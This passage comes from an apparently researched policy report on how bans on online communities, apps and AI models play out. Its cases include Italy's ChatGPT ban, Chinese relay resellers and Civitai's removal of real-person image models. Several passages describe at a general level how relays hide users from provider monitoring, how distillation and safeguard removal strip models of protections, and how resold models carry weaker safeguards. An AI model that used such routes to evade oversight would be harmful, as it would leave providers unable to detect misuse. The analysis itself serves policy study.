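Posts per user were higher on the new websites than they had been on Reddit because the people who moved had always been unusually active, not because the ban had energised them. Those whom the researchers could follow from r/The_Donald had averaged 127 posts each on Reddit, compared with 37 for all members, and they posted less after the move.

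The losses may be somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because the researchers followed members to only one website each. Some members of r/Incels reportedly moved to another Reddit community, which Reddit later banned too. The number of posts from The_Donald also recovered, with the fitted line back at about its old level by the end of the 120 days. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this recovery to the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020, and found no recovery when they left out that period. A small community can evidently become busy again when its members have news to discuss.

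The researchers looked for radicalisation using Google software that scores how toxic a comment is. They focused on posts that mentioned each group's usual targets, such as Democrats or feminism. Among users of the new Trump site, the share of these posts that were highly toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, a 42% increase over the earlier average. Members also said "we" and "us" more often, a sign that they identified more strongly with the group. The incel site showed no significant change in either measure.

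This time the same people became more hostile, so a change in membership does not explain the result. Among people from r/The_Donald who had written at least one toxic post before the move and one after it, the share of their posts that were toxic rose by about a third. For the community as a whole, the increase shrank over time, and on the fitted line most of it had gone by the end of the four months, but it did not clearly shrink among the members the researchers could follow.

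Horta Ribeiro and colleagues think toxicity may have risen because Reddit's moderators no longer enforced its rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because the incel community also left Reddit's moderators behind and did not become clearly more toxic.

### A smaller group or a milder one

The paper describes a possible trade-off between a large community on Reddit and a smaller, more extreme one elsewhere. It leaves open whether halving the number of posts is desirable if each user becomes 10% more toxic. It also stresses that toxicity rose in only one of the two communities.

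After the move, r/The_Donald's members produced about 46% as many posts as expected from the earlier trend, but the toxic share of posts about their usual targets was 1.42 times its former level. If the same share of posts mentioned those targets as before, the number of toxic posts about them fell by about a third. The actual fall was probably larger at first, because members mentioned those targets less often.

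But the harm a toxic post does depends on where it appears. An insult in a closed forum may hurt fewer people than the same insult on Reddit, where its target might read it. On the other hand, a smaller and angrier group could be more likely to encourage one of its members to commit violence, and one attack could do more harm than thousands of insults. The researchers accept that the link between their measures and real-world harm is "still fuzzy".

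They advise acting early. A ban slows a community's growth, so banning it while it is small means fewer people will move to its successor. Reddit instead hid r/The_Donald from its search results in June 2019, eight months before stopping most members from posting, and the moderators used that time to build and advertise their new site. A gradual ban may help break ordinary users' habits, as it may have done with Google in China, but it also gives organised groups time to prepare. People who produce stripped models could use a similar warning to copy a model before it disappears.

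Moving to a separate site also isolates people. Earlier research reviewed by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that users who stayed on Reddit after its 2015 bans used much less hate speech, and that attempts to recreate the banned communities there failed. These findings give a host such as Hugging Face reason to expect some benefit from removing stripped models, even if the most committed users go elsewhere.

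### Habit, substitutes and updates

Habit explains much of who kept using the banned apps. The most likely to stay were the users with the most connections and the most frequent posters on VK in Ukraine, and the most engaged users on Instagram in China. Heavy users of an AI model may also be the most reluctant to give it up, but heavy use is not necessarily dangerous. A programmer who relies on a model every day might work harder to keep it than a fraudster who needs it once a month.

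People give up a banned service more readily when a good substitute exists. Within two weeks of Ukraine's ban on VK, the site had lost 3.7 million users and Facebook had gained 2.2 million, according to DFRLab's *VK Vanishing in Ukraine?* (2017). When China blocked Instagram, which had no close equivalent there, millions of people got VPNs instead. British film fans were also more willing to try a legal service when internet providers blocked many piracy sites at once.

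An approved alternative won't replace a banned app if people don't want to use it. Iran promoted its own messaging apps, but a deputy minister admitted in 2019 that they had been "defeated", according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Official Admits to “Defeated” Attempt to Move Iranians Over to State-Sponsored Messaging*. In a 2021 poll cited by Filter.Watch, 40.4% of Iranians still used Telegram and 71.4% used WhatsApp, while no domestic app reached 9%. Russia has required phone makers to install its state-backed messenger, Max, since September 2025, but journalists and security researchers fear that the authorities can use it for surveillance, according to CPJ's *Russian independent journalists fear MAX app, new online restrictions will hinder reporting* (2026).

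Millions of the Iranians who rejected these domestic messengers accepted altered versions of Telegram that were just as exposed to the state. Unlike the domestic messengers, the altered versions kept users' contacts, groups and channels. Users of an AI model have no contacts, groups or channels to lose, so they should find it easier to switch to another model that works about as well. This is a reason to expect less conversion after a ban on a model than after Iran's ban on Telegram.

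Updates also affected how safe people were after a ban. Telegram still maintained its official app from abroad, and Durov promised to make its traffic harder for Russia to detect, so anyone with a VPN could keep using a version its developer supported. People who had switched to Telega got their updates from Telega's makers, who could change what the app did after users relied on it.

An open-weight model keeps working without updates or a connection to its developer. After a ban, people who already had an official copy would have no immediate need to replace it, unlike Iranians whose Telegram app had stopped connecting. Mainly newcomers would risk accidentally getting a stripped or malicious copy, because they would have to get the model from a stranger. Existing users would face the same risk later if they wanted something newer. If the developer stopped releasing new versions, or could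 no longer distribute them openly, strangers might be the only ones offering an improved model.

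## When ChatGPT was forbidden

A hosted model, unlike a downloaded one, stops working as soon as someone cuts the user's connection to its provider. OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Some governments, employers and teachers have forbidden it, and OpenAI itself refuses to serve several countries, but many people have kept using it.

### Italy's four-week ban

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train it. The authority lifted the ban on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

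Italians began looking for ways around the ban immediately. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses data from other EU countries to predict how often Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without a ban. On the first working day after the ban began, searches were 52 points above the prediction on Google's 100-point scale, and they averaged 21 points above it over the working week. More people also connected to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, was about 9% above the prediction that week. Searches for VPNs fell back within days, probably because people had found one that worked, although some may have given up.

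These figures don't show how many Italians kept using ChatGPT. Indirect evidence comes from programmers on GitHub, where much of their daily work is public. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Overall, the Italians' output did not change significantly relative to the others', except that they became about a third less likely to close an issue, which usually means fixing a reported fault.

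Less experienced Italians, who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ban, but the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these users down. After they corrected for having tested many outcomes, the increase in quantity was no longer clearly significant, but the improvement in quality, measured by how often other programmers accepted a user's changes, remained significant. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the first version of the paper, reported that software releases by professional users fell by about 50% for two days, but the 2024 version replaces that result.

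In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They found that Italians' productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users with the newest accounts, but more experienced users showed no clear change.

The two studies therefore disagree about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues studied a longer period, but this does not fully explain the disagreement, because they found similar overall effects in the first week alone. The studies also used different comparison countries and different measures. Bonabi and colleagues counted how many contributions people made, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a person had contributed at all that day.

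If Bonabi and colleagues are right, at least some programmers probably stopped using ChatGPT, since those who kept it had little reason to produce less. Evading the ban could also have slowed people down, but that effect should have faded once they had a VPN. Bonabi and colleagues assume that few people had one in the first week, which is doubtful because searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day. If many programmers kept ChatGPT, the true effect of losing it would be larger than 6.4%.

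Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks. People therefore probably evaded the ban more often at home, and some may have stopped using ChatGPT because their workplace forbade these tools.

### Scientists in countries without access

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. In ChatGPT's early days, anyone opening an account needed an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country. China's government has added its own restrictions.

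In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT use in preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal publishes them. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", far more often than scientists did. The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, trained a program to tell the two versions apart, and ran it on newer preprints. The program wrongly flagged between 2.0% and 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT existed, but it was not much more likely to do so for abstracts from countries without access.

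By August 2023 the program flagged about 22% of preprints from China, compared with 11% from countries where ChatGPT was legal. China produced over 80% of the preprints from countries without legal access, so the result is mainly about China. Use also tended to be higher in the others, though. The table shows how much higher estimated use was in preprints whose authors all lacked legal access.

| Preprints compared | First ten weeks after ChatGPT's release | Whole period, to March 2024 |
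|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | No difference | 7.9 percentage points higher |
| Computing, physics, mathematics and related fields | No significant difference | 2.2 points higher |
| Asian countries where English is not an official language | No significant difference | 2.2 points higher |

The most obvious explanation is that scientists who have to publish in a foreign language gain more from a program that polishes their English. Bao and colleagues allowed for this with the comparison in the last row. Researchers in South Korea, for example, have the same difficulty as researchers in China but can use ChatGPT legally. Use was still slightly higher where ChatGPT was forbidden, and the researchers conclude that the restrictions have been ineffective in science.

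That conclusion is too strong, because Chinese scientists may have wanted ChatGPT more than South Korean ones for reasons other than language, and might have used it even more if it had been legal. The figures are also counts of papers, not people, and one author with a bought account can polish abstracts for ten colleagues. In the later months some authors may have used Ernie Bot, a Chinese chatbot that opened to the public at the end of August 2023, although the gap had appeared before then. The study does show that many scientists got round the restrictions. Bao and colleagues note that people could buy ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and access to intermediary servers online.

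They also warn that scientists may be better at evading a ban than other workers, or more motivated to do so. These scientists were using ChatGPT for something harmless. A high rate of evasion can mean that a product is useful to ordinary people, so it is weak evidence that the remaining users are dangerous.

### Who would disobey a professor

*Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* (Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson, 2024) reports an experiment at a Norwegian business school that gives a clearer view of who obeys a ban. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 595 students completed an anonymous survey in which they read about an imaginary course on environmental policy and said how likely they were to use ChatGPT during it. The professor explicitly allowed ChatGPT in the version shown to about half the students, chosen at random, and forbade it in the version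 shown to the rest.

When the professor allowed ChatGPT, 87.3% of men and 82.8% of women said they were likely or very likely to use it. When the professor forbade it, the figures were 66.7% and 45.6%. Almost 55% of the students were men. In a group of 1,000 students with the same proportions, the results would look like this.

| Students who intend to use ChatGPT | Professor allows it | Professor forbids it |
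|---|---|---|
| Men (of 550) | 480 | 367 |
| Women (of 450) | 373 | 205 |
| All (of 1,000) | 853 | 572 |
| Women's share of users | 44% | 36% |

The ban would cut the number of users by a third and make the remaining group more male, although 113 men would also stop. The experiment shows another composition effect, in which a ban makes some groups stop using a product at higher rates than others, so the remaining users can differ a good deal from the original ones. But gender does not measure willingness to remove a model's safeguards, and the students were not choosing between a safer and a riskier version.

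Carvajal and colleagues suspect that the women were more inclined to follow rules and obey authority. The difference between men and women remained after the researchers accounted for other attitudes, such as whether students thought using ChatGPT was cheating. Women with the best admission grades reacted most strongly to the ban, while men's reactions varied little with their grades. Only 328 students gave a valid grade, so the pattern among the women is less certain than the overall difference. If this explanation is right, the people who keep using ChatGPT under a ban are more willing to break rules on average, as people who worry about bans expect.

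These answers are stated intentions, and young Swedes surveyed before the 2009 law against file-sharing greatly overestimated how many of them would start hiding. Students might also misjudge whether they would obey a ban. Some institutions have banned ChatGPT, including Sciences Po in Paris, but Carvajal and colleagues doubted that many would let researchers assign bans at random. A school would also struggle to enforce a ban. In the survey, 52% of men and 44% of women disagreed that professors could easily tell when a student had used ChatGPT, so for these students obeying a ban would be largely voluntary.

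The business school published guidelines on AI in December 2023. Among students surveyed before then, men were more likely than women to use AI tools all the time, but among those surveyed afterwards there was no such difference. The later group was small and made up of different students, but the change is consistent with the experiment, in which explicit permission nearly closed the gap.

### Bans at work

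A ban can deter workers even when they expect ChatGPT to save them time. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including journalism, law and software development, between November 2023 and January 2024. Among those who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took but did not intend to use it, 36% gave their employer's restrictions as a reason.

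By late 2024 only about 6% of workers in these occupations were under an explicit ban, according to Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). These workers had used an AI chatbot for work at roughly a third of the usual rate, but the gap between men and women was still about 80% of its usual size.

Where employers did not encourage chatbots, 47% of workers had used one for work, and the rate was about 12 points lower for women than for men. If these were the usual rates and there were equal numbers of men and women, a ban would reduce use to about 20% of men and 11% of women, and women's share of users would fall from roughly 44% to 35%. That is very close to the Norwegian result, even though one survey asked about intentions and the other about behaviour.

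The comparison is imperfect because employers who ban chatbots may differ from those who don't, even within an occupation. The survey also asked whether people had ever used a chatbot for work, so the count includes some who stopped when the ban began, and the bans may have deterred more people than the figures indicate.

Many Danish employers restricted ChatGPT at first because they worried about confidential data and wrong answers. By late 2024, 43% of workers had an employer who encouraged chatbot use, and 38% of firms had their own chatbot, most often a customised version of an existing product. Employers who had feared leaks could now offer workers an approved chatbot that was similar to ChatGPT but met their data security rules, much as Spotify gave Swedish file-sharers a legal alternative to piracy.

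### Buying access in China

In July 2024 OpenAI took further steps to block users in unsupported countries after it kept detecting requests from China. Resellers have since made evasion much easier. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes how they advertise openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao. Customers pay in yuan, and the reseller forwards their requests to ChatGPT or Claude through accounts registered abroad. An occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building told The Information that six of its about 30 tenants were in this business (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

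The servers that forward these requests are called relays. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays from eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000. Most run free software that anyone can install, so a relay might serve one person or thousands. The firm saw over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connect to one group of 304 relays, about 13 per relay.

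Some of these customers would probably buy from a reseller even if Claude were legal in China. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. Team Cymru says the people who supply the accounts exploit promotional offers and may steal login details. The size of the market therefore reflects low prices as well as the ban.

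Relays weaken a safeguard that hosted models normally have. Someone who reaches Claude through a VPN still needs an account, which Anthropic can monitor and close. A relay sends many customers' requests through a shared pool of accounts, so Anthropic cannot see who is behind each request. The model's safety training and any filters still apply, but it is harder for Anthropic to notice that one person has spent a week asking for help with an attack, and closing an account may only inconvenience the reseller. A ban that sends many harmless customers to relays also makes the criminals among them harder to spot. The most common relay software includes a feature for auditing prompts, which could let a reseller read what customers write.

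Customers may not get the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 resale services used for 187 academic papers, most by authors in places such as China. It tested 24 models sold by three of the services, comparing their answers with those of the official versions. Eleven of the 24 failed an identity test. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

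When given harmful requests, some resold models gave slightly less harmful answers than the official model, while others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness. A person who only wanted to get round a ban could therefore end up with weaker safeguards without choosing them, similar to what happened to Iranians who installed altered versions of Telegram. The evidence is limited, because the identity test can support a suspicion that the seller has swapped the model but cannot prove it, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend their results to the other 14 services.

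### Evading the ban without altering the model

A VPN or a relay only carries questions to the provider's servers and returns the answers, so none of these people could alter the weights of ChatGPT or Claude. Users can still try to trick a hosted model into answering a harmful request, as they could before the ban.

A company with enough money can partly reproduce a strong model by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the strong model's answers to huge numbers of questions. The company then controls the new model's weights and decides what safeguards it has. In September 2026 US security agencies warned that Chinese AI firms were doing this to US models on a large scale. Team Cymru found 17 relays that had sent Anthropic 58 times as much data as they received, which could indicate automated questioning. However, it could not read the messages, and programming software that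 sends whole files with each question would also send far more data than it received. The major US providers forbid customers anywhere to train competing models on their models' answers, so a firm that wanted to do this would have a reason to hide even if its country were not banned.

Few Italians can have switched to an open-weight model in April 2023, because there was little to switch to. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard, both hosted models, were still accessible in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues disagree and give more specific dates. They write that Bard reached the EU and Meta released its open-weight Llama to the public in July 2023, and that Claude reached Europe in May 2024. They also checked whether programmers had moved to GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant that remained legal. If many had, the ban should have done less damage to projects in languages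 that Copilot supported than to others, but the effects were similar.

Capable Chinese open-weight models are now free and legal in China, yet resellers of hosted US models still find plenty of customers there who are willing to pay and break rules to use them. This suggests that many people who evade a ban want the most capable model rather than the one that refuses least. It doesn't show how many others settled for an open-weight model, because counts of resellers don't include those people.

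If a government banned a popular hosted model today, far more of its users could move to an open-weight model than in 2023. Most would use it for ordinary work and leave its safeguards in place. But a fraudster who switched would escape the hosted provider's monitoring and could remove the new model's safeguards in minutes. The ban could therefore increase the use of models with their safeguards removed, even though nobody can remove the banned model's safeguards.

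## Banning image models that depict real people

Civitai, the main website for sharing image models that depict real people, banned them in May 2025, after people had downloaded them millions of times. Those people could keep their copies, unlike people who used ChatGPT during a ban. These models are the closest thing yet to AI contraband, and several groups of researchers have since looked for the remaining copies.

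### Models trained on one person

Open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion can draw almost anything a user describes, but they are worse at reproducing a particular person. To get a reliable likeness, someone fine-tunes the model on photographs of that person and shares the result, usually as a small add-on file that works only with the original model. Researchers call this a model variant. Anyone with both files can make unlimited new pictures of the person. 404 Media mentions variants of Vladimir Putin that could be used for satire, but most variants depict women, and people have used them to make sexual images without the women's consent.

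In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 model variants labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai at the end of 2024. These came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. People had downloaded the variants 14.9 million times since November 2022, and almost 2,400 new ones appeared in December 2024. The researchers also checked 2,083 variants on Civitai and Hugging Face and found that 96% depicted women. Some people with a "Celebrity" variant were not famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

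Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people on its own pages, but it allowed model variants that could produce them as long as the sample pictures were not sexual. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) points out that the site had no control over what people did with a variant after downloading it.

### The ban and the rescue effort

Payment processors pushed Civitai to change its rules. In April 2025 the site stopped creators from earning money with content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. A month later it banned the variants altogether, citing the payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It deleted at least 50,000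 models, more than the Oxford researchers had counted. New variants would explain most of the difference if people had kept uploading at the December rate.

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed their files. Users had begun to organise an archive earlier that month, and hundreds joined a chat group to find deleted variants and upload them to Hugging Face. By July, 404 Media had found over 5,000 of the variants there.

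These files did not clearly break Hugging Face's rules. 404 Media found nothing in the content policy that explicitly forbade models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues had read the policy more strictly, because it prohibits content published without the consent of the people represented. Both agreed that the policy prohibits sexual content made without consent.

Hugging Face at first did little about models made to generate sexual images of real people. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site made explicitly to generate sexual images of celebrities, including one that produced a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. After the reporter sent the company links, it removed some models but left others up, including a video model whose description referred to a film the actress had made at 15. A few accounts had uploaded much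 of the material, and Hugging Face did not ban the accounts Transformer had reviewed. The company changed its terms of service for account holders after eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, raised concerns about its compliance.

### How much survived

If Civitai deleted 50,000 variants and 5,000 reappeared, about one in ten were publicly available again by July. The true share was probably higher, because the archivists were still working and 404 Media could find only what their archive listed. The surviving tenth could also satisfy far more than a tenth of users if the archivists saved popular variants first, which seems likely. In the Oxford data, the 100 most popular variants made up 0.3% of the total but almost 10% of downloads.

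In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) examined 8,318 image models in an online archive, all advertised for purposes that the major hosting sites prohibit or restrict. Civitai had removed 997 of them, or 12%, but people could still download them through the archive. The 12% is a share of the archive's models, so it does not show what fraction of the models Civitai deleted are still available. Many of the models examined also depict only fictional characters.

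Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected links to models shared on 4chan, an anonymous discussion site. Nearly all the sexual models came through a single archive, and 63% of those, or about 900, had disappeared from their original site at least once. They counted only links that still worked, so their data could not include models that had vanished permanently. Still, their result shows that people who look in the right place can get hundreds of deleted models.

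The files are harder to find than they were on Civitai, where a user could search for an actress's name. The copies on Hugging Face had names such as "Test model", and 404 Media could identify them only through a separate website that the archivists had built. Wang and colleagues found the archive's files in 942 collections on Hugging Face, 80% of which had a missing or empty description. The vague labeling hides the files from casual users and also from moderators, because Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report bad content. Only 424 accounts had uploaded the files that Wang and colleagues traced, so the company could disrupt much of the archive if it chose to.

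No figures seem to exist for how often people have downloaded the variants since the ban. Wang and colleagues give totals for each site but don't separate downloads before the ban from those after it. Hawkins and colleagues provide a baseline for Hugging Face, where they found 197 variants of real people with about 78,000 downloads a month in late 2024. But they searched for the names of the underlying models, and the same search today would miss files called "Test model".

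The supply of new variants is a little easier to judge. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, followed a long-running series of 4chan threads for 165 days from June 2025 and found 156 variants depicting 141 female celebrities. That is about 28 a month, compared with almost 2,400 on Civitai before the ban. The real fall was smaller than the difference between these figures, because people also share files through private messaging apps, where researchers cannot count them. Still, people would have to share a great deal privately to replace a public website that anyone could search. Medeiros and colleagues cite Civitai's ban as evidence that hosting sites can act effectively.

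### A new law and a closure in the same week

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such images when a victim asks. President Trump had said he would sign the bill, and it became law on 19 May. MrDeepFakes, the best-known website for sexual deepfakes, had shut down on 5 May. Its operators said a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. The site had started a week after Reddit banned a deepfake community in 2018.

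In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) counted weekly activity on three other forums where people share such images: 4chan and two sites they call Website A and Website B. They treated the House vote and the closure as one shock because the two came too close together to separate. The counts cover 48 weeks, 23 of them after the shock.

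To estimate what would have happened without the shock, the researchers built a synthetic control for each deepfake section. This was a weighted mix of other pornographic sections of the same forum, say 60% of one and 40% of another, whose activity had closely matched the deepfake section's before the shock. Any gap that opened between the deepfake section and the mix afterward is the estimated effect. The researchers also repeated the procedure for each ordinary section, as if the shock had been aimed at it. A real effect should stand out from these false ones, so the last column of the table ranks how sharply each section broke from its earlier pattern.

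| Section and measure | Average weekly gap after the shock | Rank among all sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests: posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes: posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated: posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated: newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
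| Website B, fakes: posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities: posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

The 4chan section mainly measures demand. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening posts of 1,000 threads there, and 86% asked for sexual deepfakes. They conclude that the shock mostly moved activity to other sites and that the law did not deter it.

### Did the activity only move?

The increases are too large to be explained by displacement alone. MrDeepFakes had received 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors in about seven years, or roughly 134 posts a week. If all those contributors had moved to Website A and kept posting at the same rate, they would account for less than a fifth of its increase, and about 3% of the increase on the three sites together. MrDeepFakes may have been busier than average near the end, but it is very unlikely to have been thirty times busier, as it would need to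 have been to explain the whole increase. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge growth beyond displacement.

Much of the growth could have been unrelated to the shock. AI image and video tools were improving quickly in 2025, and the control, a mix of ordinary pornographic sections, cannot reflect that. On Website A, activity began to diverge from the control in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. The researchers suggest that users were anticipating the law or reacting to new British rules for websites, but better software would explain the timing equally well.

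The results from Website B are weaker still. Its AI-generated section can include images of people who don't exist, and the site had only recently introduced that label, so some of the rise may come from users adopting it. The sections for fakes and celebrities, which are more likely to contain images of real people, showed no clear change. The timing fits better on 4chan, but an attack or fault had taken the site offline for eleven days in April. There were also only ten sections to compare, so any given section would rank first by chance one time in ten.

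The study is therefore good evidence that the law and the closure did not greatly reduce deepfake activity on these forums, and much weaker evidence that they increased it. It also cannot show whether total harm increased, because it counts posts and contributors, and most people who visited MrDeepFakes presumably only watched. A post on 4chan disappears within days, while new viewers could keep finding a video on a permanent website for years.

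MrDeepFakes allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that people on 4chan's request board often described the women as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. The most worrying kind of conversion would be if someone who used to watch fake videos of actresses began to request images of a classmate because MrDeepFakes had closed. Nobody has followed individual users from one site to the other, so there is no evidence of how often this happened. Civitai's ban in the same period could have had a similar effect if people who could no longer download a variant asked a stranger for pictures instead.

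Cui and colleagues explain the change in victims differently. On the same 4chan board in early 2026, 56% of the sexual deepfakes they identified showed people who were not celebrities. They attribute this mainly to newer tools, which can work without a variant trained on the person. A ban on variants does little to protect these victims, because hardly anyone would have published a variant of a private person anyway.

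### A threat that nobody carried out

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the three forums were taking deepfakes down. Website A offers no way to request removal, and its servers and web addresses appear to be connected to Belize. 4chan explains how to request removal under the Act, but its posts usually disappear before anyone could process a request. Website B is more cooperative and lists over 700 performers, publishers and other sites whose material it has agreed not to host.

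The law had also barely begun to operate. The study measures its effect from the House vote, three weeks before the Act was signed. Platforms had a year after that signing to set up a removal process, so the duty to remove images began only in May 2026, well after the data end. In Stigler's terms, the penalty had increased, but the chance of receiving it was still close to zero.

The researchers tested whether an announcement alone would deter people, and it seems it did not. Sweden's 2009 law against file-sharing did deter people for a few months, but it let copyright holders identify users, whereas people on 4chan post anonymously. Medeiros and colleagues found that many members of the deepfake communities they studied knew about the relevant laws and were not worried by them. Regular prosecutions might change that, and a study that ends in September 2025 cannot rule that out.

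Pressure on companies worked faster than the threat of legal action against individuals. Without court action, payment processors got Civitai to change its rules within weeks, and the loss of one supplier was enough to close MrDeepFakes. This pressure works less well against a forum that takes no payments and can find another supplier abroad.

### The case for friction

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that making harmful models harder to get reduces harm even when some copies remain. It rejects what it calls the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that one company's precautions are pointless if another company takes none. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up if their first search finds nothing. A determined expert will carry on, but experts are a minority.

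They cite research on piracy, which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though anyone who kept looking could still find the pirated copies. But those users, like the ones affected by the British site blocks, could get the same film legally. A boy who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute, so he may give up or search for longer.

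Their other main evidence is about Stable Diffusion. Its developer trained the first version on loosely filtered internet material that included pornography, then removed adult content from the training data for the second. Civitai has 37,075 sexual variants of the first version and 186 of the second. It has 19,015 of a later version, SDXL, for which the developer did not say whether it had filtered out such content.

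People abandoned the second version for non-sexual purposes too, so the fall in sexual variants is weaker evidence that filtering worked than it first appears. The ratios that Kamachee and colleagues report imply about 75,700 non-sexual variants of the first version and 930 of the second, a fall of almost 99%. The sexual share of all variants fell from about a third to a sixth. Filtering did seem to make the model less useful for sexual images, and users complained about this, but most of them could keep using the first version, which they had already downloaded. The comparison shows that friction can drive people away from one model, but it is weak evidence of whether they made fewer sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's design and users' preferences may also have contributed to the decline.

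Civitai's ban is a better example of friction because it affected variants of every image model on the site at once. Someone who wants a ready-made variant now has to know that an archive exists, and there is no longer an obvious public place to post new ones. That should stop some casual users, though a committed one can still find hundreds of files. It is less clear whether the users who give up were doing much harm, since the Oxford figures do not cover what people made with the files they downloaded.

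Private victims depend more on action against "nudify" services, websites and apps that produce a fake nude from an ordinary photograph. Medeiros and colleagues report that nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have had cases of students using such tools on classmates since 2023. These services run on their operators' own servers, so a regulator can put pressure on a company that has a business to protect. Late in 2025, eSafety took action against the British-based operator of three of the services most visited from Australia, and the services withdrew from the country. Three more followed in 2026, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*. The regulator defends this as a way to make such services harder to access. A survey of students before and after the withdrawals would show whether they stopped making fake nudes or found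 another service.

### Britain's offence of possession

The possession offence in the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026, described earlier, applies to copies on people's own computers, which a hosting site's ban cannot reach. In July 2025, Transformer noted that neither Britain nor the United States had explicitly banned the distribution of tools for making non-consensual sexual images. The new offence covers only tools for making such images of children. A model variant that depicts an adult actress is still outside it, even though sharing a sexual deepfake of her is already a crime in England and Wales (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, Oxford press release, 2025).

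The offence is too new for its effects to be measured. It is more likely to be enforced than a general ban on image models would be, because police already investigate people who make and share these images and can look for the tools on the devices they seize. Kamachee and colleagues describe an operation in early 2025 that led to dozens of arrests in an online community with hundreds of members. The suspects were under investigation for the images. A law against the tools would let prosecutors charge someone who had a tool but had not yet used it.

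Anyone evaluating the offence will need to account for how fast the problem was already growing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, found about 265 times as many realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 as in 2024, based on the percentage that Kamachee and colleagues quote. A comparison with countries where the same tools are available but possession is still legal would help separate the law's effect from that growth.

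## Proposals to ban Chinese open-weight models in the United States

Some American politicians and officials have proposed restricting AI models from China whatever people use them for, whereas Britain's possession offence covers one narrow class of tools. By December 2026 Congress had restricted Chinese models only in defence and intelligence systems, so predictions of a wider ban's effects have to rely on earlier cases.

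### The Hawley bill

In January 2025, the success of DeepSeek's R1 model caused American technology stocks to fall sharply. On January 29, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill to separate the American and Chinese AI industries. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would prohibit anyone from importing AI technology developed in China, starting 180 days after the bill became law. It would also prohibit exports of AI technology to China and joint research with Chinese institutions.

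The bill punishes importing with the penalties in an existing export control law. Someone who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model could face up to 20 years in prison, a fine of $1 million, or both, according to 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*. The bill also sets fines of up to $100 million, but only for organisations that do AI research with Chinese partners.

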